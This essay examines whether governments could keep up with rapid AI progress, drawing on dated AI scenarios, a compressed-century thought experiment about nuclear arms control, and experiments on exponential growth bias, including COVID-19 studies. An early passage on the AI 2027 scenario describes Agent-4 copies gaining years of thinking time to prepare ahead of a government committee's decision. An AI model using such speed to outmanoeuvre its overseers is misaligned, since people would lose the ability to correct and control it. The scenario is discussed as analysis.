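Governments in this story act fairly quickly by ordinary standards. The White House responds to the theft of Agent-2 within the month, to Agent-3 in about two months and to Agent-4 in about one. Kokotajlo and colleagues get this speed by leaving nearly every decision to a president, a few advisers and a committee of about ten, while Congress mostly issues statements and subpoenas. A government could believably act this way in an emergency, but we can infer little from that about how fast it could write a new tax code or design a system of unemployment insurance.

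The governments still fall behind. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs about 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at roughly 50 times human thinking speed. Each copy can therefore do about four years' worth of thinking in the month between Agent-4's arrival and the committee's decision. If officials cut their response time from two months to one, Agent-4 would still have had years of thinking time to prepare for their decision.

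The story also has bottlenecks inside AI research. The copies of Agent-3 are worth 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed, yet they make OpenBrain's research only about four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and extra programming is worth less and less. Six months later, the multiplier has risen to about 50, which means it has doubled roughly every seven weeks. The argument that politics can't keep up depends heavily on those two multipliers. If the second were 10, the scenario's governments would have much more time.

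At least one of the authors has since concluded that the world should try to gain that time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a plan, presented by Thomas Larsen, to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The plan calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, partly because governments would otherwise have too little time to work out policy.

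### "A History of the Future"

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* is a scenario from the same year with a longer horizon. It describes how things might go if current trends in AI continue, and it is extremely specific on purpose. The first part runs from 2025 to 2027 and includes governments realizing how important AI is. The second, from 2027 to 2030, includes the start of a race to build robots and a struggle over the supply of chips. The third covers 2030 to 2040, when white-collar work ends and robots take over more of the physical economy.

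One reader on LessWrong, the forum where the complete scenario appeared, agreed with its author that by around 2030 AI would be able to do basically all cognitive work without human intervention. The reader wanted governments to start planning for this soon, perhaps through a new United Nations body that includes large companies. Governments would have about five years from the scenario's publication to found the body, agree on a plan and carry it out. That is longer than the White House ever has in *AI 2027*, but the task is much larger, since many countries would have to consent and most people would need a new way to make a living.

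The three parts cover two, three and ten years. If AI makes each year more eventful than the last, one might expect the later parts to cover less time. *AI 2027* has a similar pattern, with one chapter per month through most of 2027 and one per year by 2029. The simplest explanation is that authors know less about distant years and write about them in less detail. But readers can easily mistake a lack of detail for slow change, so a decade summarized in one part may seem calmer than a year split into monthly chapters.

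### The gaps between milestones

The table below gives the average time between milestones. For *AI 2027*, a technical milestone is the arrival of a leading AI system more capable than any before it, counting from January 2027, and an institutional milestone is a US government decision on AI. Releases of cheaper versions, thefts and elections don't count. For *Peace Through Prophecy*, the milestones are the main turning points in Wagner's own summary, plus the latest date for AGI under the contest rules.

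| Work | Technical milestones | Average gap | Institutional milestones | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Peace Through Prophecy* | 2040, 2045 | About 5 years | 2024, 2038, 2040 | 8 years |
| *AI 2027*, to the race ending | Jan, Mar, Sep, Nov 2027 | 3.3 months | Feb, May, Aug, Oct 2027 | 2.7 months |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Sep 2027; Feb, Apr 2028 | 3.5 months | Oct, late 2027; Jul 2028 | 4.5 months |
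| *A History of the Future* | Not counted | – | Not counted | – |

*A History of the Future* has no figures because its three periods are too broad to date individual milestones. In the other rows, institutions act about as often as new systems appear. If authors had sped up science tenfold and left politics at its present pace, the gaps between institutional actions would be far longer than the gaps between new systems.

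These figures are sensitive to which events are counted, though. An average gap depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of events, so one more White House decision between February and October 2027 would cut 2.7 months to 2. The count also gives a new security rule the same weight as a treaty. Authors also select events to carry a plot. Each American decision in *AI 2027* is included because it responds to something the AI or China has done, and the scenario omits the thousands of routine decisions a real government would make in the same months. Another reader could reasonably pick other milestones and reverse the order of the two columns.

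These works are well-known pieces with dates in them, mostly by people who already worry about advanced AI, so they aren't a representative sample of the genre. A writer who had never thought about the speed of politics would be less likely to produce a dated scenario. We can use the figures to refute the claim that every imagined future has slow institutions, but not to estimate how common such futures are.

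### A century in ten years

Using a real century avoids one of these problems, because nobody invented its events to suit a plot. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade, and in their second version only technology speeds up. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a nuclear bomb in July 1945. At ten times the speed, the discovery comes in mid-1926 and the test in January 1927, about eight months later.

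The Cuban Missile Crisis ended in October 1962, and about nine months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In the compressed century, the crisis comes in October 1928. If diplomats still need nine months to negotiate, they sign the treaty in July 1929, a month after the first moon landing, when technology has reached the level of 1970. The treaty would still be useful, but technology would have advanced by the equivalent of almost eight years while they negotiated it.

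The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in July 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear test. If the century from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into ten years, that test would happen at the start of 1927. Diplomats who still needed 23 years would finish at the start of 1950. The compressed century would have ended in 1935, and at the same speed technology would have advanced another 150 years by 1950, so on these numbers arms control looks hopeless.

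But governments spent much of those 23 years waiting for a reason to negotiate, and part of that reason was that more countries were getting the bomb. China's first test, in October 1964, would move to December 1928. If serious bargaining began only then and took the same three years and eight months as in reality, the treaty would be ready in September 1932, with technology at the level of late 2001. That is still very late, but much earlier than 1950. To estimate how badly institutions would lag, we need to separate the time people spent thinking and bargaining from the time they spent waiting for events that would now come sooner.

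The exercise also assumes that technology can speed up while people don't. But the American bomb needed people to persuade a president, build factories and train workers, and the main project took about three years. If those people had worked at their normal speed, the bomb could not have been ready eight months after the discovery of fission. For AI to produce the compressed century, it would have to do much of this work itself or find ways around it. Such an AI could presumably also help diplomats draft treaty text or design inspections. It would be harder to shorten the time that two hostile governments need to decide whether they trust the result.

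## Laboratory experiments on exponential growth bias

Nobody knows what the world will look like in 2045, so it is hard to show that someone imagining that future has misjudged compounding. Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem by asking people to continue a short series of numbers. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment of this kind in 1975.

In one experiment, participants saw five yearly values of a pollution index (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and estimated by intuition what the index would be five years after the last one. The values are e^x for x from 1 to 5, rounded to whole numbers, so each is about 2.7 times the one before. The tenth value is 22,026, and participants' estimates were far below it.

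Wagenaar and Sagaria described the estimates with a simple model. In the true series, the index grows each year by a factor of e^b, where b measures how steep the series is (here b = 1). According to the model, people behave as if the yearly factor were

α × e^(βb)

β is the share of the true exponent that participants take into account. α reflects their willingness to give large answers, however steep the series is. Somebody with α = 1 and β = 1 would answer perfectly. Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that, for most participants, β was about 0.2 with numbers and only 0.04 with graphs.

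Someone with β = 0.2 and α = 1 multiplies the pollution index by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72. This person expects the index to reach about 403 after five years, when it would actually reach that value after one. Raising α to 1.1 increases the five-year estimate to about 650, which is only 3 percent of the correct value, 22,026.

On this account, people correctly multiply rather than add, but they use too small a factor. In support, Wagenaar and Timmers point out in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that it made no difference whether participants jumped straight to the final year or estimated every year on the way. Those who went year by year used the same low factor at each step, whereas someone extrapolating linearly would have added the same amount each time.

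### A series with several possible answers

The experimenters never told participants that the pollution index grew by a constant percentage. Jones objected in 1979, and again in *Perception of inflation* (1984), that without a stated rule no single continuation of the series is correct. Many curves pass through or near any five points. The table below gives the tenth value under four possible continuations.

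| Method | Tenth value |
|---|---|
| Add the last increase (93) every year | 613 |
| Extend the best-fitting quadratic curve | 955 |
| Extend the simplest polynomial that fits all five numbers exactly | 4,353 |
| Multiply by e every year | 22,026 |

A participant who answered 4,353 could have reached it with a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, that fits every number shown. The experimenters would still have counted the answer as a fivefold underestimate. Even a participant who recognized exponential growth would have been slightly off, because the numbers are rounded. They grow from 3 to 148 by an average factor of 2.65 a year, which gives a tenth value of about 19,350.

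Even so, the typical answers of 400 to 650 are close to the straight line or below it, so participants allowed for little or no further acceleration in a series that had accelerated at every step. Given Jones's objection, it is impossible to say exactly how wrong these answers were, but almost any curve that continues the acceleration gives a higher number.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the study "seriously flawed" and criticizes the experiment's design. He is troubled that researchers increasingly cite the study, and urges them to read what they cite closely enough to catch such errors early. He presents the case partly as a reminder that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth, and doesn't conclude that people are good at judging it.

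Besides the missing rule, another weakness of the group's later experiments is that the arithmetic was too hard for the time allowed. Wagenaar and Timmers gave participants 20 seconds per problem, while Timmers and Wagenaar gave them 30 and told them not to use formal mathematics. Hardly anyone can multiply 148 by 2.72 five times in their head in that time. A low answer might therefore come from someone who understood the growth but estimated the product badly.

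The other weakness is the subject matter. The instructions asked people to suppose that nothing would interfere with the growth, but pollution and energy use do not really grow without interference. Some participants may have lowered their estimates because they knew this. That would be trend damping, which is often sensible outside the laboratory.

These problems mainly affect estimates of the bias's size. A β of 0.2 in a task with no stated rule doesn't mean that people take account of a fifth of the exponent when they know the growth rate. Comparisons between groups that saw the same kind of problem under the same conditions are safer, because the missing rule and the time limit applied to everyone. The best way to test whether the bias exists at all is to tell people the rule.

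### Inflation at a stated rate

Gideon Keren did this in a study he published in 1983. In one condition, he told Canadian participants that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation over that period had been 70 percent a year. They then had to predict the price 13 years later, assuming the same rate. The correct answer is

3.00 × 1.70^13 = $2,971

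The median answer was $20.70, less than a hundredth of that. Participants were told the rule and knew that the rate would stay the same, so neither Jones's objection nor a reasonable expectation of slowing can explain the error. Mental arithmetic may explain part of it, but doubling the price every two years, which is easy to do and still too slow for 70 percent inflation, would have given $192 after 12 years.

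Jones and Keren agreed that people underestimated the price but disagreed about how they reached their answers. In Keren's fit of the 1975 model, participants behaved as if the price started at $5.73 instead of $3.00 and rose 70 percent a year for 2.43 years instead of 13. Jones found this implausible because participants knew the true starting price and number of years and had no reason to replace them. He thought they extended the simplest curve with a similar shape, which for an accelerating series is a quadratic. The best-fitting quadratic gives $55.40, which is much closer to $20.70 than the exponential is.

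A straight line fits even better. The last price increase was $1.24, and adding that amount 13 times gives $19.12. This match doesn't prove that participants added $1.24 a year. We can learn little from one median, because several quite different methods can produce roughly the same number.

In his reply, *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, Keren (1984) also argues that the existing data cannot separate the two theories and that different experiments would be needed. The quadratic that Jones fitted to Keren's prices had three adjustable numbers and the exponential model had two, although Jones had claimed that his model needed fewer. Keren gave his two numbers a psychological interpretation and saw no comparable one for Jones's. He thought that people use too small an exponent, sense that the result is too low, and raise the starting price to compensate,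 but not by enough.

The dispute matters less if the model is only a summary of people's answers. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, describe "as-if" models, which are meant to predict what people believe without explaining how they came to believe it. In such a model, a β of 0.2 means that people answer as though they had used a fifth of the exponent, whether or not they calculated with one.

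Keren mainly wanted to know whether experience helps. Canadians had lived through only low inflation, so he also tested people in Israel, where prices had been rising very fast. The Israelis underestimated too, but by significantly less, and he confirmed this in a further experiment after Israel changed its currency. Jones drew the same conclusion from his own model, in which the Canadians' answers lay below the quadratic and the Israelis' above it.

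Canadians and Israelis differ in more than their experience of inflation, so Keren's comparison can't show that inflation alone caused the difference. It is still the best evidence in these early studies that the bias depends partly on what people are used to. It also shows that learning from experience can be limited, since people who dealt with rapidly rising prices every day still guessed too low.

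### More numbers and falling numbers

In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether showing people more data would reduce underestimation. They showed 128 psychology students in Leiden a series of either three numbers (3, 20, 148), five numbers, or seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). All three versions lie on the same exponential curve between the same end points. Jones had proposed in 1977 that people fit the simplest polynomial that passes through every number. If so, those who see more numbers should give higher answers.

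| Numbers shown | Polynomial prediction | Typical answer | Exponential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | About 780 | About 8,100 |
| 5 | 2,625 | About 440 | About 8,100 |
| 7 | 4,035 | About 320 | About 8,100 |

The typical answers in the table come from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the results. The answers fell as people saw more numbers, so this version of Jones's theory fits the results only when people see three numbers. The results don't rule out the version he defended in 1984, in which people use a quadratic however many numbers they see.

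Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth by the differences between neighboring numbers. The first difference is 17 in the three-number version and 2 in the seven-number version, so the same growth looks weaker with seven numbers. They also found that β was close to zero in every condition. Seeing only a few widely spaced numbers made students expect a large answer, but did not help them tell a steep series from a less steep one.

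The extra numbers in this experiment divided the same stretch of growth more finely, and nobody saw a longer stretch. The researchers told some students that the five numbers covered three years and others that they covered seven. The answers hardly changed, but both groups saw the same numbers. The experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt that monthly figures help more than yearly ones, but it didn't test whether 20 years of data would help more than five.

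The effect does not depend on numerals either. Wagenaar and Timmers presented growth without numbers in their pond-and-duckweed experiments, published in 1979. Participants again did worse when they saw more stages of the growth.

Inverting the series helped much more. Timmers and Wagenaar reasoned that a rising quantity can often be described by a falling one. As population grows, there is less land per person, and as prices rise, a dollar buys fewer liters of gasoline. The falling counterpart of the pollution series is 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and it reaches 3 after another five years. Timmers and Wagenaar expected many readers to find a fall to 3 easier to believe than a rise to 22,026, although the two series contain the same information.

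They tested this with 21 falling series on 35 students in Utrecht, and asked one of two groups to predict the value five years ahead. The median β in this group was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the numbers, compared with about 0.2 for rising series. The most accurate quarter of the group answered almost correctly, while the least accurate quarter gained little or nothing from the falling series.

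The other group estimated when the series would reach a certain level, and did even better. The right answer was always 1980, and at least three quarters of the answers were 1982 or earlier. Asking for a date instead of an amount might reduce the error, although Timmers and Wagenaar tried this only with falling series.

The falling series also count against the idea that people draw straight lines. The series drops by 694 between its last two numbers, 1,097 and 403, so a straight line would take it below zero the following year. The students made the opposite mistake and expected it to fall too slowly. Either people extend rising series in a straight line and treat falling ones differently, or they underestimate the rate of growth or decline in both cases.

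Timmers and Wagenaar had a simpler explanation for why the task became easier. The correct answer for a rising series is far outside the range of the numbers people have seen, while in a falling series most of the change has already happened and the answer has to lie between the last number and zero. They compared the rising task to testing people's strength by asking them to lift 1,000 kilograms, which everybody fails, so the test can't show who is stronger.

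### Graphs

In a second experiment, Timmers and Wagenaar gave 27 students 72 graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve. The two curves in each graph would reach the edge at the same moment, but the students saw only the beginning of the curves and had to judge which would get there first. In 67 percent of their judgments, the students chose the curve that changed quickly at first and then slowed over the one that started slowly and sped up.

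The students underestimated curves whose fastest movement was still to come, whether the early change was upward or downward, so their bias was not specific to growth. The effect was large for the most strongly bent curves and absent for the gentlest. An exponential rise is hard to judge from a graph because the steep part that would identify it has not happened yet.

In later research with 521 participants, people accurately extended scattered points along a straight line, with little bias. When the points were scattered around an exponential curve, they consistently underestimated its continuation, whether they typed a number or pointed to a place on the graph. Pointing requires no arithmetic, so difficulty with large numbers cannot be the whole explanation.

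The pattern of errors was consistent with people occasionally mistaking the exponential curve for a quadratic one, which is close to what Jones had proposed. Even if people make this mistake only occasionally, their estimates will be too low on average, though many of their individual answers may be reasonable.

Participants did better when they knew more mathematics and when the graph showed a clean curve instead of scattered points. A logarithmic scale also helped, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people are good at extending. Equal distances on such a scale stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

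In another experiment, however, logarithmic charts led people to make mistakes when describing what a graph showed, while ordinary charts led to mistakes in prediction. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can easily look like steady, modest growth. A short lesson significantly reduced both kinds of error. Students of formal sciences benefited more than humanities students, although the two groups had done equally well before the lesson, so mathematical training helped only after people were taught how to apply it. Researchers tested other ways of presenting growth during the COVID-19 pandemic.

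### Savings and debts

Most participants in the early studies were students who had nothing to gain from a good answer. Saving for retirement is a better test of whether the bias matters, because interest compounds for decades and the saver bears the cost of a mistake. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, so they grossly underestimated the balance at retirement.

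Economists have a model of this error with a single number, here called θ. If r is the yearly interest rate and T the number of years, a saver expects each dollar to become

(1 + θr)^T + (1 − θ)rT

With θ = 1, the second term disappears and the saver compounds correctly. With θ = 0, the first term is 1 and the saver treats growth as linear. For values in between, the saver compounds part of the interest and adds up the rest.

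Suppose someone deposits $100 at 7 percent for 40 years. The correct balance is 100 × 1.07^40, or about $1,497. With θ = 0, the saver expects $380. With θ = 0.5, compounding at 3.5 percent turns $100 into $396, and 40 years of simple interest at the other 3.5 percent adds $140, for a total of $536. A saver who is halfway to the correct rule expects only about a third of the correct balance. Over long periods, partial understanding corrects little of the error, because most of the growth comes from the compounding that this saver leaves out.

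The model also predicts that a saver with θ below 1 will repeatedly find more money in the account than expected and raise planned spending each time. A borrower with the same bias will repeatedly find that the debt has grown more than expected and have to cut back. Someone whose mistakes were random would be surprised in both directions. When economists measured the bias in a representative sample of the US population, people's savings were consistent with the model, although people who misjudge interest may also differ from others in ways that affect how much they save.

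Timmons and McGowan (2024) cite research on household finance, including a 2009 study by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, as evidence that naive consumers tend to project compound interest in a straight line, and that even consumers who know about compounding don't allow enough for it. But they also argue that people systematically underestimate "straightforward accumulation", the total that builds up when money is added without compounding.

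If they are right, part of what looks like exponential growth bias in savings is unrelated to exponential growth. A person who saves 200 dollars a month for 40 years pays in 96,000 dollars before any interest, and might underestimate even that total. This doesn't fit easily with the finding that people extend straight lines on graphs accurately, but the tasks differ. People can see the line on a graph and only have to continue it, while a saver has to add up hundreds of payments without seeing them. To isolate the bias, researchers would need to ask the same people about savings with and without interest.

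### Whether people know that they are wrong

A wrong intuition does less harm if people distrust it and check. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) studied this in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* by giving participants financial incentives and offering to sell them help with the arithmetic. They distinguished arithmetic errors, which are mistakes in multiplication that a pocket calculator can fix, from conceptual errors, which come from misunderstanding the growth or being overwhelmed by a complicated problem. A calculator doesn't help a saver who multiplies 7 percent by 40, because the resulting $380 comes from the wrong method.

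Cordes and colleagues varied the difficulty of the tasks, so that a calculator was worth much more in some than in others. People who understood their own errors would have paid more for help where it improved their answers more, but participants' willingness to pay was hardly related to the benefit. Cordes and colleagues conclude that participants didn't really understand how the two kinds of error combined to produce their mistakes.

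Overconfidence is only one possible reason for a weak link between what people pay for help and how much it benefits them. Overconfident people pay too little, but others may pay too much by buying a calculator for a problem it can't solve. In either case, people can't tell when their intuition needs checking. Offering everyone a calculator will leave many errors in place, because some people won't use it when it would help and others will enter the wrong calculation.

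The results also matter for legislators. Teichman and Zamir (2022) observe that legal scholars have hardly mentioned exponential growth bias, though it is directly relevant to several pressing legal issues. Unlike the students in Leiden and Utrecht, legislators can ask economists and statisticians to do the calculation. But they first have to suspect that a calculation is needed, and the participants who bought arithmetic help were poor judges of that.

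## The COVID-19 test of the bias

In March 2020 the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in the United States rose from a few dozen to about 200,000. This let researchers test exponential growth bias on a real process that participants followed in the news and had good reason to fear, instead of an invented pollution index.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three studies in the second half of that month with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In the first study, participants guessed how many cases the country had had on each of the previous five days. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and their average guesses lay almost on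 a straight line. Participants can't have been allowing for a future slowdown, because the five days were already over. Memory may explain part of the error, though, since someone who recalled one figure from the middle of the week and filled in the rest with small steps would produce the same pattern.

In the second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that US cases were doubling every three days. The guesses of those who read it curved upward more than the other half's, though still less than the real count. The warning both described the error and gave the doubling time, so we can't tell which of the two helped.

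In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half estimated only the final number. The others first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173 percent higher. Cases doubled every three days, so the correct answer was 32 times the starting number, and participants who worked in three-day steps only had to double a number five times. In the pollution experiments, estimating each intermediate year had made no difference, but those participants didn't know what factor to apply at each step.

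Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, found a problem in the data from this third study. Estimates should spread out as people look further ahead, but the participants' estimates varied as widely at the first step as at the last. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10 to 15 percent of the participants did not read the questions properly or clicked at random, which would push the averages up.

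Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated the study in November 2020 with 124 political science students in Germany. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number for 9 April. Students advised to double the figure every three days gave estimates 142 percent higher on average than the rest. Jäckle and Ettensperger had expected these students to show less bias than the Americans, since most had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months. But without advice they did about as badly. The advice may have worked partly by revealing that the growth was exponential, which the other students had to notice for themselves. This doesn't apply to the American study, where both groups knew the doubling time.

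### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of the problem matters. On 25 and 26 March 2020, they gave 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities a scenario in which a country has 974 cases of a disease. Some students read that cases grow by 26 percent a day, and others that cases double every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. Measures such as distancing would cut growth to 9 percent a day in the first version and lengthen the doubling time to eight days in the second. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, while others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. Schonger and Sele asked all the students not to use calculators.

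The percentages in the table are the shares of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

| Question | Correct answer | Median with growth rates | Median with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast spread | About 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow spread | About 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | About 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
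| Days to 1 million, fast spread | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to 1 million, slow spread | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing the spread | About 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

If 974 cases increased each day by 26 percent of the starting number, they would reach about 8,600 after 30 days. The median answer of 15,000 is higher, but much closer to this linear estimate than to the correct answer of about a million. When growth was described with doubling times, the median answer was 256,000, which happens to be the result of rounding 974 to 1,000 and doubling it eight times instead of ten. Most people can double a number several times in their head, and the worst they do is lose count of the doublings.

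The students judged the benefit of slowing the disease even less well than its growth. The benefit is the number of cases with fast spread minus the number with slow spread. Among students who answered this question first, 66 percent of those given growth rates and 76 percent of those given doubling times estimated a benefit smaller than the difference between their own later estimates of the two numbers. This error matters in practice because governments facing an epidemic usually choose between faster and slower growth and rarely have the option of stopping it.

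Asking about time instead of cases largely removed the bias. Timmers and Wagenaar had obtained good answers by asking for dates, but only with falling series, while Schonger and Sele's students gave good answers with rising ones. The median student got the date exactly right, which can't be explained by errors looking smaller in days than in cases. At 26 percent a day, cases multiply tenfold in ten days, so an error of ten days is equivalent to an error of a factor of ten in cases. Amodei's "extra year or two" for AI safety is also an amount of time gained, the form that these students judged best.

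Most of the students knew about the bias. Among those who estimated cases, 83 percent of the growth-rate group and 91 percent of the doubling-time group thought that other participants' answers to the fast-spread question were too low, though most of them had guessed too low themselves.

### Numbers, graphs and logarithmic scales

During the pandemic, most people saw growth as a chart. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) compared predictions people made from charts with those they made from plain numbers. Their 334 participants, from 43 countries, saw three weekly case totals from an unnamed country and predicted the next two, with a small bonus for coming within 5 percent. The data came from Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Banerjee and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where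 0 is a perfect prediction and 100 percent is a prediction of no further growth. The typical error was about 48 percent with charts and 37 percent with numbers.

Participants predicted upward curves rather than straight lines, but the curves hardly depended on the data. In the early German figures, the weekly increase grew about eightfold from the fourth week to the fifth, while the median participant expected it to grow 2.4-fold. In the later German figures, it only doubled, and the median participant expected it to grow by almost exactly that much. Participants couldn't tell from three totals which of these would happen next, so some of the errors were unavoidable.

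People in countries with at least 1,000 cases made larger errors than people in countries with fewer than 100. Keren had found the opposite with inflation, where experience seemed to help the Israelis. Banerjee and colleagues were puzzled by their result and suggested hope or reassuring official messages might explain it. People living under restrictions may also have expected the restrictions to work.

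Logarithmic charts had mixed effects. In Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues' *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and estimated the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31 percent a day, their estimates were nearly right with a logarithmic scale and significantly lower with an ordinary one. For the faster outbreaks, the worst underestimates came from ordinary charts whose axis ran to 10,000 cases instead of 1,000. A newspaper makes this kind of chart when it plots a country at the start of its epidemic beside one that is weeks ahead, which makes the first country's curve look flat.

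Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) made the opposite recommendation in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They had shown about 2,000 Americans a chart of US deaths up to 18 April and asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had increased more. About 84 percent answered correctly with an ordinary scale, compared with about 41 percent with a logarithmic one. The logarithmic group's predictions for the following week were also less accurate and tended to be too high.

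Differences between the curves help reconcile the two experiments. Hutzler and colleagues' outbreaks were still growing by at least 22 percent a day at the end. In the week that Romano and colleagues asked about, US deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256, a doubling time of about two weeks. Someone who extends the earlier, steeper part of the US curve will overshoot. Hutzler and colleagues also explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers beforehand, an explanation that newspaper readers often don't get.

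### When the epidemic slows

All infectious diseases can grow exponentially in a susceptible population, as King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Microbial Primer*, but not for long. If the disease in Schonger and Sele's scenario kept doubling every three days, a country the size of Switzerland would run out of people to infect about ten days after its millionth case.

Real epidemics often slow much earlier, because people who hear of deaths avoid one another and governments impose restrictions. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* compares models of the first COVID-19 wave in 20 US locations. In at least 18 of them, models in which transmission falls as deaths rise fitted the data better than a model with constant transmission. The constant model underestimated how transmissible the virus was but overestimated total infections. A forecaster who ignores behavior can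 therefore worry too little at first and still predict too many infections overall.

In the German students' task, doubling 50,000 cases every three days from 25 March gives 1.6 million on 9 April. The United States had about 460,000 confirmed cases by then, so a student who did the arithmetic perfectly would have been too high by a factor of more than three. Answers below 1.6 million counted as evidence of bias, although some were closer to the actual number. The experiment measured whether students could extend a given rate of growth, but a good forecaster also has to judge how long that rate will last.

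In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 other people for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). The experts' predictions for the end of the year were more accurate, but both groups substantially underestimated the pandemic. Such a forecast depends on later waves and government decisions as much as on compounding, so we can't attribute the whole error to exponential growth bias.

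People sometimes forecast epidemics better than models do. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared human and model forecasts of influenza or COVID-19. People tended to predict cases better, while the models predicted COVID-19 deaths better. The human forecasters may have benefited from knowing things that the models left out, such as a new restriction.

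### From better estimates to policy

In Lammers and colleagues' second and third studies, the participants who received help were also significantly more supportive of social distancing. In the third study, their higher estimates statistically accounted for the extra support. This statistical link is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups, because the researchers randomly assigned the method of estimating, not the estimates.

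Jäckle and Ettensperger asked about four measures separately. Students who had received advice rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher on a 10-point scale. The differences for closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time teaching from home were small or absent. Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that everyone can see how fewer contacts slow a virus, while most people already accepted masks. The pattern could also be due to chance, since if the four answers were independent, there would be about a 19 percent probability of at least one passing the usual significance test by luck.

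The evidence from charts is weaker still. Romano and colleagues report that the type of scale changed policy preferences, but in a simple comparison the two groups hardly differed in their willingness to wear masks or their support for closing businesses or for a tax to pay for masks. The differences appeared only after statistical adjustments, some of them for answers participants gave after seeing the chart. Adjusting for such answers can create a difference the chart didn't cause. Even then, the people who saw the ordinary scale wanted businesses to stay closed for longer but were less supportive of closing them at all.

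In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (2020), Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart in early April. Support for staying at home was essentially the same in all three groups. More than half of the participants already gave the highest possible score, so a chart could not have raised average support much.

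These experiments measured opinions within minutes of a lesson or a chart. A government's decision depends on much more than that, and may depend less on public intuition than the experiments suggest. When Schonger and Sele's students guessed 15,000 cases and the correct answer was a million, Switzerland had already closed its schools, universities and non-essential shops. Citizens can support a drastic measure because they trust the people who did the calculation, and Sevi and colleagues think this is largely what happened in Canada.

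## How well people have forecast AI progress

Some people who expect rapid AI progress think that everyone else makes the same mistake as Wagenaar's students. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* says that people assume trends are linear, while the length of task that AI can complete doubles about twice a year and would grow by a factor of a million in a decade. The arithmetic is right, since 20 doublings make 1,048,576. But people can underestimate AI progress without misjudging exponential growth.

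In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner conclude that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to misjudge compounding. They also conclude that motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true, leads people to reject the unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. They ran two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*. In one question, participants imagined that AI would match human intelligence in 20 years, then said how positive they felt about that future.

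In his doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) had already tested both ideas on Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. In one study, 802 people chose whether humans or computers were more intelligent, and by how much (a hundred, a thousand or a million times). They then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year (1, 25, 50, 100 or 250 percent). Meikle calculated what their answers implied for 50 years later and showed them the result. Someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent and chose 50 percent learned that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7. Half of the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

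Average agreement with the result was 4.29 among people who read about computers overtaking humans and 4.54 among those who read about chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who chose growth of 50 percent or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle attributes the gap to motivated reasoning, because people would rather not be overtaken. But 4 is the middle of the scale, so even the people who read about humans leaned slightly towards accepting the result. Participants may also have found it less plausible that computers would overtake humans than chimpanzees, regardless of what they wanted.

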